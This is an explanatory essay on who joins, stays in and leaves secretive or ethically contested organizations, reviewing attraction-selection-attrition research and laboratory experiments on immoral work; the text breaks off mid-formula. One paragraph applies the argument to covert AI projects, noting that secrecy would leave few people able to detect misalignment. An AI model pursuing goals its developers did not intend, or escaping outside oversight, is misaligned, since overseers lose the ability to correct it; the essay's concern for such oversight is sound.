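# Who Joins, Stays in and Leaves Secretive and Ethically Questionable Organizations

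## The claim about who staffs secret and contested organizations

People who go to work for a secret police force, a covert weapons program or a cigarette maker are unlikely to be a random sample of those who could do the job. Some possible recruits never hear of the opening. Others hear of it and want no part in it, and a few find it more appealing than ordinary work. The employer then chooses among the people who come forward, and some of them later leave. The practical questions are what kind of staff this process produces and whether that staff would handle dangerous work less safely than a more ordinary one.

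An organization is *contested* if a large share of its potential recruits consider its mission or methods wrong. The definition depends on what recruits think, whether or not they are right, so the same employer can be contested in one country and respectable in another.

### Secrecy and a contested mission

Many contested organizations are also secret, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one property to the other. Secrecy limits who can learn about a job and who can criticize it. A contested mission repels some recruits and attracts others.

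Bletchley Park, Britain's code-breaking center in the Second World War, was secret, but its mission was not contested. According to the Open University, more than 10,000 people eventually worked there or at its outlying sites, and all of them swore never to talk about it. Few Britons of the time would have objected to reading German military messages, but hardly any recruits knew before they joined that this was the work. Ann Mitchell recalled in a 2013 interview, *Ann Mitchell, née Williamson*, that she had just finished a mathematics degree at Oxford when the university's appointments board sent her to a place she had never heard of. Her interviewers could not tell her what the work was. Several weeks later she received a letter offering her a post as a "Temporary Assistant in the Foreign Office", again with no description of the work, and she gladly accepted. She learned that the work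 was code-breaking only in a two-week training course after she arrived.

Mitchell knew that she was joining a government office in wartime, but she could not decide whether to take the job based on what it involved. Who got in depended far more on whom the recruiters could reach. Much of the recruiting happened through personal connections or Oxford and Cambridge, and the Open University notes that this made the staff more upper class than the population.

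The secrecy continued after people joined. In an interview published by Bletchley Park (2022), another veteran described reading and signing the Official Secrets Act in front of a severe army captain with a gun on the table. Junior staff did not understand the whole operation and did not discuss their work outside their own office. Mitchell told her family that she did office work, and they asked nothing more. People who work this way cannot ask a friend whether their work seems right, and they will not read in a newspaper that it is wrong. This probably did little harm at Bletchley, but when many people would condemn an organization's mission, the same secrecy removes a check on its work.

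Tobacco is the opposite case. Philip Morris International (2026) sells its cigarettes openly, reports to investors every quarter, and lists the "diminishing social acceptance of smoking" among the reasons people buy fewer of them. Applicants know what the company makes. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) point out in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* that both Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco thought the effect of their image on recruitment serious enough to disclose to shareholders and regulators in 2015. Facebook had similar trouble attracting top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users.

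Contested work repels some people, which changes the mix of people willing to do it. One of the hypotheses Schneider and colleagues set out to test is the obvious one, that such work attracts the people who mind it least. They also mention the opposite possibility. Someone who wants to reduce the harm of tobacco or firearms might see a cigarette or gun company as the best place to do it, by designing safer products or marketing them more responsibly. Some contested organizations, such as security services and revolutionary movements, also have a cause that part of the public believes in fervently, whereas few people feel that way about cigarettes.

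When an organization is both secret and contested, the two properties can partly work against each other. People who object to the work of an open but contested employer do not apply. A secret employer may hire such people because they do not yet know what the work involves, and their objection can then appear only later, as a wish to leave. If leaving is dangerous or forbidden, it may not appear at all. A researcher who looks only at applicants would therefore miss these objections in a secret organization.

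### Attraction, selection and attrition

Benjamin Schneider, an organizational psychologist at the University of Maryland, developed the standard account of how organizations come to have the people they have. (The economist who studied immoral work is Florian Schneider.) In a 1987 article he argued that "the people make the place". Schneider (2020), in *People Management in Work Organizations*, restated the idea that what an organization is depends on who is attracted to it, who is selected and who remains. On this view, accounting firms differ from advertising agencies because different kinds of people join them, and a firm's formal structure matters less than managers tend to think.

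His theory is called *attraction-selection-attrition*, or ASA. People apply to organizations where they expect to fit, the organization picks those who seem to suit it, and those who fit badly leave. All three processes favor similarity, so the people who remain should be more alike than the people who might have joined. The process is a cycle because those who stay shape the organization's character, which affects who applies next. AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework*, a university guide to the theory, gives the example of a start-up whose founders are engineers with a taste for risk. Similar engineers apply, interview well because they sound like the team, and stay because they like the informality. Cautious hires leave within a year. After five years, the company needs careful operators but cannot recruit them.

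Attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) theory describes ordinary firms with nothing to hide, and even for them the evidence is mixed. For example, *ASA Theory* (Billsberry, 2004) cautions that applicants may be choosing a type of work more than a particular organization.

The similarity can result from *self-selection*, meaning people's own choices to apply, stay or leave, or from selection by the organization, which often narrows the field on purpose. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, observe that employers who recruit from the same few universities and screen with the same tests and cut-off scores restrict the range of people they can hire, and so often seem to be creating uniformity themselves. Bletchley, for example, relied on Oxford and Cambridge. Its staff were alike in class, but code-breakers from grand families had not necessarily wanted the job more than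 miners' daughters would have, since miners' daughters were less likely to be asked. Attrition can also involve both kinds of choice, because people resign and employers dismiss them.

*Socialization* is a change in people's values or conduct caused by working in the organization. It can produce a staff that looks the same as one produced by selection. Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, an earlier statement of his views, complained that researchers kept crediting socialization with effects that selection might explain. They watched new police officers, priests and military recruits go through training and concluded that the training had formed them. But police recruits had often already served in the military, so an observer who meets disciplined officers at the end of a military-style course cannot tell how much of that discipline they had before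 they started.

The two processes can also reinforce each other when a job strengthens the mild inclination that led someone to take it. Schneider cites the sociologists Mortimer and Lorence, who found over ten years that rewarding work tended to strengthen the values that had led people to choose it. This especially complicates the interpretation of *moral disengagement*, Albert Bandura's name for the ways of thinking that let people do harm without self-reproach. A guard who says he was only following orders may have arrived with that habit of mind or picked it up from colleagues. Recruiting different guards would help if he arrived with it, but if he learned it on the job, his replacement would learn it too.

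### The claim in four steps

The claim about secret and contested organizations applies the ASA cycle to an unusual kind of employer and then adds a consequence for safety. It runs:

1. The people who join differ from the pool of people who could have joined.
2. Selection by the organization and attrition widen the difference.
3. The difference concerns traits that matter for safety.
4. Safety practice suffers as a result.

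*Safety practice* is what staff do to find, report and fix dangers, including stopping work when necessary. Three traits are most often proposed to explain the difference. *Moral aversion* is how much a person dislikes taking part in work seen as immoral, and researchers measure it by what the person gives up to avoid such work. *Ideological commitment* is the belief that the organization's cause is right and justifies the harms and sacrifices it involves. *Risk appetite* is a willingness to accept a chance of serious loss for a possible gain.

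The steps can fail separately. Bletchley's staff certainly differed from the British population, in social class and in education, and nothing about that difference suggests that they were careless. An employer may also narrow the gap that attraction opened: a secret service has good reason to turn away the reckless, who get caught, and the indiscreet, who talk. (The claim could survive this. If joiners differ enough from the start, it is enough that later stages do not undo the difference.)

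People's traits also predict their conduct less well than they seem to. A believer in the cause might hide a fault to keep the work on schedule, or might check everything twice because so much depends on it. Rules, supervision and equipment also affect safety, and a mediocre staff under strict procedures may work more safely than a conscientious one without any. Evidence that an organization attracts unusual people therefore supports the first step of the argument, but doesn't show how those people will behave or how safe their work will be.

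A *covert AI project* is an effort to build or use advanced AI that its leaders hide from those entitled to oversee it and that many would consider illegitimate. The claim matters for such a project because few people would be in a position to notice *misalignment*, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that secrecy would leave a few dozen people to judge whether the newest systems can be trusted. If incautious people had been more likely to end up in that group, there would be no outside reviewers to make up for it.

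### How modest differences multiply

A staff can become very unusual even if no stage of the process is very selective. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in odds, which are the number of people of a given type divided by the number of other people in the pool. A type that makes up 20% of a pool has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

At each stage some fraction of the type gets through, and some fraction of everyone else. The *relative pass rate* is the first fraction divided by the second. If 30% of the type apply and 20% of the others do, the relative pass rate at attraction is 1.5. For attrition, getting through means staying. Each stage multiplies the number of people of the type by one fraction and the number of others by another, so it multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two:

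odds among staff = odds in the pool × relative pass rate at attraction × relative pass rate at selection × relative pass rate at attrition

Take an invented pool of 100,000 people, 20% of them of the type, with relative pass rates of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.4.

| | Of the type | Others | Share of the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 20,000 | 80,000 | 20% |
| Apply (30% against 20%) | 6,000 | 16,000 | 27% |
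| Get hired (13% against 10%) | 780 | 1,600 | 33% |
| Stay (70% against 50%) | 546 | 800 | 41% |

The three rates multiply to 2.73, which raises the type's odds from 0.25 to about 0.68, or its share from 20% to about 41%. Any one of these stages alone would have raised the share to somewhere between 25% and 27%, a shift that a small survey could easily miss. A small difference in yearly retention can produce the attrition figure. If 96% of the type and 90% of the others stay each year, the relative pass rate after five years is about 1.4.

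Each rate has to compare only the people who reached that stage. In the example, 3.9% of people of the type in the original pool get a job, compared with 2% of the others, a ratio of 1.95. That ratio already includes the effect of attraction, so using it as the selection rate and multiplying it by the attraction rate would count attraction twice and wrongly put the type at 51% of the staff.

Pass rates can also fall below 1. Suppose the employer in the example distrusts the type and hires its members at 0.6 times the rate of other applicants. The type then makes up 24% of staff, not far above its starting share. Because one stage can offset most of the increase from the other two, evidence about applicants alone is not enough to infer what the staff will be like.

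The effect of the same filters depends on how common the type was to begin with. With the original rates, a type that is 1% of the pool becomes just under 3% of staff, while one that is half the pool becomes 73%. With filters of this size, a large majority of staff could share a disposition that was already common in the pool, such as a moderate tolerance for risk, but people with a very rare disposition would still be a small minority.

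The formula assumes that nobody changes type after joining, but socialization can change people. Suppose that 80 of the 800 others in the last row adopt their colleagues' way of thinking. The type now makes up 47% of staff. A researcher who knew only the pool and the final staff would calculate a combined relative pass rate of about 3.5 instead of the true 2.73, and would mistake the effects of the job for selection. To separate selection from socialization, researchers have to measure the same people before and after they join.

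## Tests of the attraction-selection-attrition theory in ordinary organizations

Few researchers have been able to measure people before they join an employer and again years later. Most tests of ASA theory instead examine whether the staff of ordinary companies are as alike as the theory predicts. The *homogeneity hypothesis* is that people within an organization come to resemble each other more than people across organizations do. Researchers have mostly tested it on personality, although Benjamin Schneider's theory also covers values and attitudes.

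Studies can support the attraction-selection-attrition theory by finding that the average employee differs between organizations, or that the range of people within each organization narrows. One finding does not guarantee the other. For example, two companies can have clearly different averages while each still employs almost every kind of person.

### The founder and the danger of uniformity

Schneider, Goldstein and Smith's 1995 update of the theory traces the process back to the founders and describes an organization's goals as an expression of their personalities. Those goals attract people like the founders, as in the earlier example of the start-up run by engineers, and by the time the founders retire, those people are doing the hiring.

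Giberson's *Embedding Leader Traits*, an early version of *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (2005), tested the theory in 32 small and midsize companies in the American Midwest. Founders still led 18 of them. Giberson surveyed the leaders and 467 employees whose hiring they had influenced, then correlated each leader's scores on 15 personality traits and values with the average scores of that leader's staff. The correlation averaged 0.48 and was positive in 29 of the 32 companies.

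That result is weaker support than it looks, because people's profiles tend to have a common shape. If most people care more about kindness than about power, any leader's profile will somewhat resemble that of any staff. Giberson also compared companies one trait at a time, which removes this problem. Higher-scoring leaders had higher-scoring employees on only one of the five personality traits, agreeableness, and on two of the ten values. Two more values were near the threshold of significance. The strongest link was for benevolence, at 0.43.

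Schneider thought uniformity was dangerous because a staff of similar people would be slow to notice and respond to changes in the outside world. Bretz and colleagues summarize an early version of his warning, in which the organization stagnates, declines and then dies unless someone counteracts the drift toward uniformity. Later evidence is more favorable to uniformity. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, a European study that also reviews earlier work, cites research on 47 military teams in which the teams whose members were more alike in agreeableness performed better. It also cites a link between uniform personality and financial performance across 152 companies. Neither result refutes Schneider, since a uniform staff might do well until conditions change.

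### The 1998 test and a European replication

The best-known test of the hypothesis is *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998), which used personality scores for about 13,000 managers from 142 US organizations. According to Billsberry, these were mostly middle-aged white men who had filled in the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator while attending a leadership course. The questionnaire places people on four scales: extraversion or introversion, reliance on the senses or on intuition, judgment by logic or by personal values, and a preference for settling matters or for staying open to new information. Some critics consider it unfit for serious research, but several later studies of the hypothesis also used it, so their results are at least comparable.

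The researchers used a multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA), which compares the averages of many groups on several scales at once. The organizations differed by more than would be expected by chance. Which organization people belonged to accounted for 24% of the variance in their scores, or 16% after the researchers allowed for differences between industries. If the 24% is a joint figure for all four scales, as is usual with this test, it corresponds to only about 7% on each scale.

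The European study found smaller personality differences between organizations. It covered 2,745 managers from 165 organizations in 30 countries, again with the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, and used a model that separated the effects of organization, industry and country. The organization accounted for 0.3% to 4.1% of the variance, depending on the scale, while differences between individuals accounted for 93% to 97%.

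A significant MANOVA also doesn't test the second half of the hypothesis, that members of the same organization are alike. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, argue that differences between organizations are not direct evidence of likeness inside them. Researchers can instead calculate how closely the members of each organization agree. Bradley-Geist and Landis (2012), in *Homogeneity of Personality in Occupations and Organizations*, did this for 1,103 managers from 25 organizations, and their results mostly supported the hypothesis.

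In the European data, by contrast, only about 11% of organizations showed significant agreement on two of the scales, and 34% and 39% on the other two. On every scale, more than half of the countries did. But the averageountry contributed about 90 managers and the average organization only 17, which made agreement within a country easier to detect, so the difference doesn't show that nationality makes managers more alike than their employer does. The benchmark was also lenient, because it treated every score as equally likely in a random group. Real scores usually bunch together, which makes any group look more alike than it is.

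All of these studies measured organizations at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether an organization is becoming more uniform or separate the effects of selection from those of socialization. Researchers have to study attraction, selection and attrition separately to find out where the resemblance comes from.

### Attraction and the problem of occupation

Bretz and colleagues ran the earliest experiment on attraction. They measured 14 psychological needs in 211 students and showed them filmed recruitment interviews with two fictional employers. One employer rewarded individual performance, while the other tied rewards to company-wide success and encouraged long careers. Each student received a hypothetical job offer from both employers and had to accept one.

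The students who chose the first employer scored slightly higher on need for achievement, 56.1 against 53.9. The groups hardly differed on the other 13 needs. The difference in need for achievement missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.076), and chance alone would produce about one result that strong among 14 measures. The students' full set of scores predicted their choices no better than chance.

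Students choosing between imaginary jobs may not behave like real applicants. Billsberry therefore studied 621 applicants for graduate posts at nine British utility companies. He compared the values they wanted in an employer with the values that senior managers attributed to the company. His control group was job seekers at the universities where the companies usually recruited.

A few companies and departments at first seemed to have attracted people who suited them, but the advantage disappeared when Billsberry compared applicants only with people who wanted the same type of work, such as accountants with other accountants. In 14 such comparisons of company values, applicants fitted better in nine and worse in five, and none of the differences was significant. Some of the groups had fewer than ten applicants, so he could have missed a modest effect, but probably not a large one. One explanation,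 from heads of university careers services, is that graduates decide what work they want and then apply wherever the salary and location are acceptable.

Occupation is a serious rival explanation for why colleagues resemble each other. The staff of an accounting firm may be alike because they are accountants, whatever the firm is like. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues, in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, studied 6,582 people in eight organizations and eight occupations and found that people had similar personalities within both. Some other researchers who compared the two found that occupation or job had the larger effect. The 1998 study's adjustment for industry answers only part of this objection, because two companies in the same industry can employ very different mixes of engineers and salespeople.

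Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, extend the objection to age, sex, education and ethnicity. People notice these before they know anything about a colleague's personality. A researcher who measures only personality may attribute to it the effects of an obvious social difference. Schneider and his coauthors could reply, as they wrote in 1995, that the theory's predictions apply equally well to demographic diversity. But if colleagues are alike mainly in age and schooling, researchers can infer little about their dispositions from that similarity.

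### Attrition

Attrition is easier to isolate, because a researcher can test a group of new employees and wait to see who leaves. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* (Bretz and Dreher, 1990) used the records of a multinational oil company that had tested 529 managers, professionals and technical staff within two years of hiring them in the mid-1960s. The 174 who were still there after 15 years had about the same average scores on all ten personality scales as those who had left at various points, and their scores varied no less. Because all the scores dated from the start of people's careers, socialization could not have distorted the comparison.

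Bretz and Dreher calculated that they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect that explained 1% of the variance. This figure is too high because they averaged the sizes of overlapping groups, which counted the 174 long-serving employees four times. For the four separate groups they compared, the chance is a little under 50% for a 1% effect and a little under 80% for a 2% effect. But if 70% of one type and 50% of the others stayed, as in the invented example used earlier to illustrate the odds formula, attrition would explain nearly 4% of the variance. Bretz and Dreher would very probably have detected an effect that large in the oil company's records, at least for the traits on the test.

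Denton (1999), in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, compared 87 store managers at a book retailer by length of service. If misfits leave, veterans should be more alike than newcomers. The veterans were more alike on three of the four Myers-Briggs scales, but not significantly, and they varied more on extraversion. When Denton grouped the managers into 15 districts, those with longer average service had significantly less variety on one scale and significantly more on extraversion. With so few managers, neither result is strong evidence. Jordan, Herriot and Chalmers had earlier studied 344 managers in four British organizations and found that senior managers were no closer to their organization's typical personality than junior ones. Denton notes that they measured seniority by rank, which is not the same as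 length of service.

### Separating the stages from socialization

Oh and colleagues measured what each stage contributes, using personality data collected at several points in time, from several samples and with more than one questionnaire. Organizations became more uniform inside and more distinct from one another, to varying degrees. Selection contributed most to the uniformity within organizations, and attraction to the differences between them. These results are compatible because a company's reputation can shift the average personality of its applicants without narrowing their range, and recruiters then narrow the range by choosing similar people. The narrowing was strongest for extraversion, and the differences between organizations grew most in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress.

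*The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) added a direct test of socialization, but in occupations instead of employers. It used a German household survey that measured personality four times between 2005 and 2017. For each pair of people, it added up the differences between their answers to 15 questions to get a distance from 0 to 90. In the data for 2005 to 2009, which covered 11,607 people, pairs were 23.4 points apart on average, and pairs in the same occupation were 22.8 points apart.

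Rossetti and colleagues found evidence for every process they tested, and every effect was very small:

- **Joining.** People with similar personalities entered more similar occupations. Personality, age and sex together explained 0.3% of the variation in how different those occupations were. (The survey shows only which jobs people took, so this figure combines attraction with selection.)
- **Leaving.** Between 2005 and 2009, the people who stayed in an occupation had started 22.85 points apart from one another and 22.90 points apart from those who left. The gap was wider between 2013 and 2017, at 0.35 points.
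- **Socialization.** Among people who stayed in their occupations from 2005 to 2009, those in the most different occupations ended up about 0.45 points further apart than those in the same one, after allowing for how far apart they had started.

The statistical test for leaving overstates the strength of the evidence because it treated about a million pairs as separate observations, although each person belonged to many pairs. The socialization result matters more here, because people's personalities in the German data shifted while they stayed in their jobs, by amounts no smaller than the effects of people leaving. This weakens the possible defense of ASA theory that adult personality is too stable for a job to change it much, so likeness among colleagues must come mostly from who joins and who leaves.

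### From ordinary firms to secret ones

These studies of companies give no reason to expect everyone in a secret organization to have the same personality, since most of the variety in personality remained even where researchers found an effect. But a few employers could be very unusual even if the effects across many employers are small. Suppose differences between organizations account for 4% of the variance in a trait that follows a bell curve. In an organization whose average score is two standard deviations above the mean of all organizations' averages, about 18% of staff would score as high as the top 10% of people generally. A secret police force could be that unusual, or more so.

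Researchers may also have measured the wrong traits. Extraversion, for example, probably has little to do with whether someone would work for a cigarette maker. After their null result, Bretz and Dreher suggested studying attitudes, values and interests instead. Moral aversion and ideological commitment are much closer to values than to temperament, and Giberson's companies differed more consistently in their employees' values than in their personalities. But a person's surroundings affect values more than personality, so socialization is harder to rule out when colleagues share values.

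The stages also work differently in secretive or ethically questionable organizations. Billsberry's graduates could treat one utility company as much like another, but few people would treat a tobacco company or a security service as just another employer. Attraction could therefore be far stronger than in his data when recruits know about a contested mission, and even weaker than in his data when secrecy hides the mission, as it did at Bletchley. The oil company's employees could resign and work for a competitor, so its records provide little evidence about staff who cannot leave safely.

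## Attraction: weak moral aversion and the pay for immoral work

The idea that moral aversion affects who takes a job and what it pays dates back at least to 1776, when Adam Smith wrote that opera singers and dancers earned exorbitant sums partly because the public thought their trade discreditable. He argued that if opinion changed, more people would apply and the pay would fall. Schneider and colleagues turned this reasoning into a model of immoral work and tested it on Swiss wages and in two laboratory labor markets.

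### A model of who takes the job

In the model, a worker accepts a job if

w − c − θ × I ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c is the cost of the effort and u is the value of the worker's best alternative. I is the job's immorality as people generally perceive it, and θ (theta) is the worker's own moral aversion. Someone with a θ of zero treats a cigarette factory like any other factory. Rearranging the condition gives a cutoff of (w − c − u) / I. People accept the job if their θ is at or below the cutoff and refuse it otherwise.

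Suppose the effort costs 5 francs an hour and the best alternative is worth 15, so a morally neutral job has to pay 20. A job with an immorality score of 2 pays 26. The cutoff is (26 − 5 − 15) / 2 = 3, so everyone whose moral aversion, θ, is at most 3 accepts. If opinion turns against the work and its score rises to 3, the cutoff drops to 2. People with a θ between 2 and 3 now refuse, and an employer who still needs them must raise the wage to 29. The model's first prediction is therefore a wage premium for immoral work.

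The second prediction is sorting, meaning that at any given wage, the people who accept are those who mind the work least. Among them, those with the weakest aversion gain the most. Someone with a θ of 0.5 would have done the job for 21.50 francs but earns 29, because the employer has to pay enough to attract the most reluctant person it needs.

The premium therefore depends on the size of the workforce. A firm that can fill every post with people whose θ is 0.5 or less has to pay only 21.50, so its premium is small even though its staff is very unusual. A firm that has to recruit people with a θ of up to 3 pays far more and gets a more ordinary staff. So a small premium is not evidence of weak sorting, and the staff of a small organization can be more unusual than that of a large one.

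In the model, everyone also views the job the same way, but people disagree about whether a contested mission is wrong. A security officer with a high θ may still accept the job because he thinks the work is honorable. Because I measures only what people perceive, the model predicts no premium and no sorting while a secret employer hides its purpose.

### Swiss wages

To test the first prediction, Schneider and colleagues combined ratings of how immoral various industries are with wages from the Swiss Labor Force Survey for 2010 to 2016. They first chose 20 industries themselves, including gambling, weapons, tobacco and banking. Because that choice might have favored their hypothesis, they then had research assistants who did not know the research question choose 50 industries. The table gives the difference in hourly wages associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived immorality.

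| Industries | Raters | Wage difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen by the researchers | 177 students | 14.8% | 6.7% to 22.9% |
| 50 chosen by assistants | 45 students | 7.4% | 2.0% to 12.9% |
| 50 chosen by assistants | 303 members of the public | 9.1% | 5.3% to 13.0% |

These estimates control for workers' age, sex, nationality, experience and managerial duties, and for the size and sales of the industries, but they are still only correlations. The model holds the cost of effort constant, while real industries differ in many unmeasured ways. Lenders may pay well because they are profitable or need scarce skills, whatever the public thinks of them. People might also judge an industry more harshly because it pays well. The survey did not measure workers' moral aversion, so it cannot test the second prediction.

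### A market for harmful advice

In a laboratory, researchers can vary the morality of a job while holding everything else about it constant. In 2017, Schneider and colleagues recruited 240 participants, mostly students, for a laboratory experiment in Zurich and first measured their moral aversion with a lying task. Each participant stated what number they would report to a partner for every possible roll of a die. They earned 5 francs plus the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying about any roll below 6. If the partner trusted a lie, the partner earned nothing and a donation to UNICEF shrank by the cost of one child's malaria treatment. If the partner trusted an honest report, the donation grew by the same amount.

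The researchers classed 66 of the 240 people (27.5%) as less averse because they lied at least once for gain and never told a lie that cost them money. Of the other 174 people, 161 always told the truth and 13 told at least one lie that cost them money.

Participants then spent 15 rounds in groups of six, bidding for work as advisers in a labor market. An adviser recommended one of ten options to a client outside the laboratory, who did not know what the options did. Nine options earned the client a franc and paid for a child's treatment, while the tenth earned the client nothing and took a treatment away. Advisers in the neutral market had to recommend one of the nine good options. Those in the immoral market had to recommend the bad one, on a form stating that it would save the most children and pay the client best. Clients followed the advice 84% of the time.

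In the immoral market, the less averse participants asked for work in 90.6% of cases and the more averse in 61.6%. Not asking meant refusing the job even at 50 francs a round, the highest wage anyone could request. More than a fifth of the more averse participants never asked for work, compared with 4.3% of the less averse. In the neutral market, participants refused work only three times in more than a thousand decisions, and the two types asked for almost identical wages. The less averse are therefore unlikely to have simply been keener to earn money in any market.

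Immoral work also paid about 2.60 francs more per round than neutral work, which paid around 2.90. The gap grew over time, even though people who stayed out of the immoral market could see what those in it were earning.

The less averse were 1.47 times as likely as the others to be willing to work (90.6% against 61.6%). Under the odds formula from the first section, this raises the odds of the less averse type from 0.38 to 0.56, and its share from 27.5% of the pool to about 36% of those willing to work. The less averse held a job in about 76% of rounds and the others in about 50%, so the less averse made up 37% of those hired, and competition over wages barely increased their share further. Nearly two-thirds of those willing to do the job, which consisted of lying to cut funding for children's medicine, were still from the more averse group.

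Two features of the design probably weakened the sorting. There were as many jobs as workers, so firms seldom had to turn anyone away, and the model predicts the strongest sorting when jobs are scarce. Participants also knew that each recommendation had only a one in four chance of reaching a client, which may have made the job easier to accept. However, Schneider and colleagues registered the experiment in May 2020, three years after collecting the data, so the registration could not have stopped them from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. This is a minor worry because the difference in willingness to work is large.

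Some evidence also links behavior in the laboratory to career preferences. Several days before the experiment, and before seeing any question about morality, nearly all the participants rated how willing they would be to work in 20 industries and for 26 well-known companies, including Philip Morris, Nestlé and the Red Cross. The less averse participants were more willing than the others to work for companies and industries that a separate group of people rated as immoral, while the two types hardly differed in their willingness to work for neutral ones. The jobs were hypothetical, but Schneider and colleagues found that people who took more of the immoral work in the laboratory had also expressed more willingness to enter industries rated as immoral.

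### When refusing prevents no harm

In the first experiment, refusing to work might have prevented some harm, because a firm that hired no one sent its client no advice. The more averse participants may therefore have stayed out because they wanted to protect the children or because they did not want to take part themselves. Outside the experiment, people who want to prevent harm might join a harmful organization to reform it, but people who don't want to take part in harm would probably stay away even if they could reform it.

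Schneider and colleagues ran a second experiment in 2023 to separate the motives, and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. It had 354 participants and three kinds of market. In the immoral market, workers selected the false statement that gun violence is an uncommon cause of death among American minors, which would be shown to Americans in a later survey. They also moved money from a donation to Everytown for Gun Safety to one for the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns against gun regulation. Only 11.6% of participants thought doing this was ethical. Workers in the moral market selected a true statement and moved money the other way, and those in the neutral market did similar tasks with no consequences.

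Each round had exactly four of these jobs. If too few people would work for less than 15 francs, computer workers took the remaining jobs, so refusing a job did not stop it from being done. Taking one gave a worker the chance to do some good. In the immoral market, a worker could give up 0.20 francs of pay to reduce the transfer from the standard 0.60 francs to 0.40. In the moral market, giving up the same amount raised the transfer from 0.40 to 0.60. Someone who cared only about results should have found the two markets equally attractive.

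In the immoral market, 96.8% of the less morally averse participants asked for work, compared with 79.4% of the more averse. The more averse also demanded higher wages, 1.98 francs against 1.13. The less averse were 21.5 percentage points more likely to have a job. In the moral and neutral markets, the two groups did not differ significantly. Immoral work paid about half a franc more than moral or neutral work, and in the last five rounds its average wage was 1.59 times that of moral work. One participant in the immoral condition gave up substantial earnings and left the experiment, knowing that this would not change the donations.

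This is fairly strong evidence that many people intrinsically dislike taking part in immoral work. It counts against the hope that contested organizations will attract reformers. However, most of the more averse participants still asked for work, and a few may have wanted to limit the damage.

In both experiments, everyone in a market could see the photograph of each person who took the work, so some of the aversion may have been concern about reputation, though probably not much, since students in this pool rarely recognized one another. Secrecy removes that concern, so someone who would be ashamed to tell friends about a job at a tobacco company might accept an equally objectionable job that nobody would hear about.

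The second experiment also raises a doubt about the measure of moral aversion. The lying task was almost the same as before, except that lies now moved money from Everytown to the NRA instead of reducing malaria treatments. It classed 53.7% of people as less averse, nearly twice the share in the first experiment. The samples came from the same pool of students, though six years apart. The most likely explanation is that more people will lie when the harm seems less serious to them. If so, the less averse are not a fixed type of person, and how many an organization can find depends on what it asks people to do.

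### How the workers behaved once hired

Schneider and colleagues expected people in immoral work to give up pay to do good less often, because the people who took such work cared less about morality. Across the moral and immoral markets, less averse workers did give up pay to do good less often, in 16% of cases compared with 40% for more averse workers.

The prediction about the markets was wrong. Workers chose to pay to reduce the harm in about 34% of immoral jobs, but to increase the benefit in only about 17% of moral ones. Sorting went in the expected direction but was too weak to matter much. The reported employment rates imply that less averse workers made up about 63% of those hired for immoral work and 56% of those hired for moral work. Multiplying this 7-point difference by the 24-point gap in conduct gives an expected effect of about 2 points, but the actual difference was 17 points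 in the opposite direction.

The researchers offer three explanations, and are careful to say that they thought of them only after seeing the result:

- **Income.** Immoral work paid more, and people may be readier to pay for a good deed when they have more money. Workers did choose the costly option more often when wages were higher. Allowing for wages reduces the difference between the markets from 17 points to 10, which is no longer statistically significant.
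- **Moral cleansing.** People who had accepted a job they thought wrong may have seen the option as a cheap way to repair their opinion of themselves.
- **Moral licensing.** People doing good work may have felt entitled to keep the money.

The experiment could not test the last two. Another comparison suggests that the jobs changed people's behavior, and that unmeasured differences between the people hired for each kind of work cannot fully explain the result.

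In the only experiment that tested the idea, immoral work attracted people with weaker moral aversion, but they did not do more harm as a result. This finding is narrow because reducing the harm cost 0.20 francs, the employer openly offered the choice, and no colleague could see who had taken it. An engineer who delays a weapons test because of his scruples gives up much more and cannot hide them. Workers' traits also still mattered within each market, so a staff made up entirely of the more averse would probably have reduced the harm more often than the staff the immoral market attracted.

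### Dishonest recruits in India and honest ones in Denmark

Most governments are not ethically questionable employers, but studies of who wants to work for them show that the same kind of job can attract less honest people in one country and more honest people in another. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that Indian students who cheated on a simple task were more likely to want government jobs. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found that Danish students who wanted to work for the government cheated less than their classmates.

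In the Indian study, 669 final-year students in Bangalore rolled a die 42 times in private and wrote down the results, earning more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but 34% reported totals that an honest person would reach or exceed only about 1% of the time. Students with totals above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to prefer a government job. That estimate is imprecise, but an analysis using the full range of totals gave a clearer result in the same direction. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity also tended to prefer government jobs.

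Hanna and Wang then checked whether the task predicted misconduct at work. They gave it to 165 government nurses whose attendance Hanna and Iqbal Dhaliwal had tracked through surprise visits over more than two years. Nurses who scored above the median were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent when they were supposed to be working. Their scores did not predict the attendance of doctors at the same health centers, so badly run centers are probably not the explanation. But nurses with longer government service had higher scores. Years in the job may have made them less honest, or honest nurses may have been more likely to quit, and a single round of testing cannot show which. The student results do not have this problem, because the students had not yet started their careers.

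Barfort and colleagues studied 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen, fields that supply a large part of Denmark's senior officials. Each student silently guessed the result of a die roll, saw the result on a screen and then reported the guess, winning money if it matched. They did this 40 times. An honest student wins one time in six. A student who cheats in some share of rounds wins all of those and a sixth of the rest, so the researchers could estimate how often each student cheated:

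cheat rate = 6/5 × (share of rounds won − 1/6)

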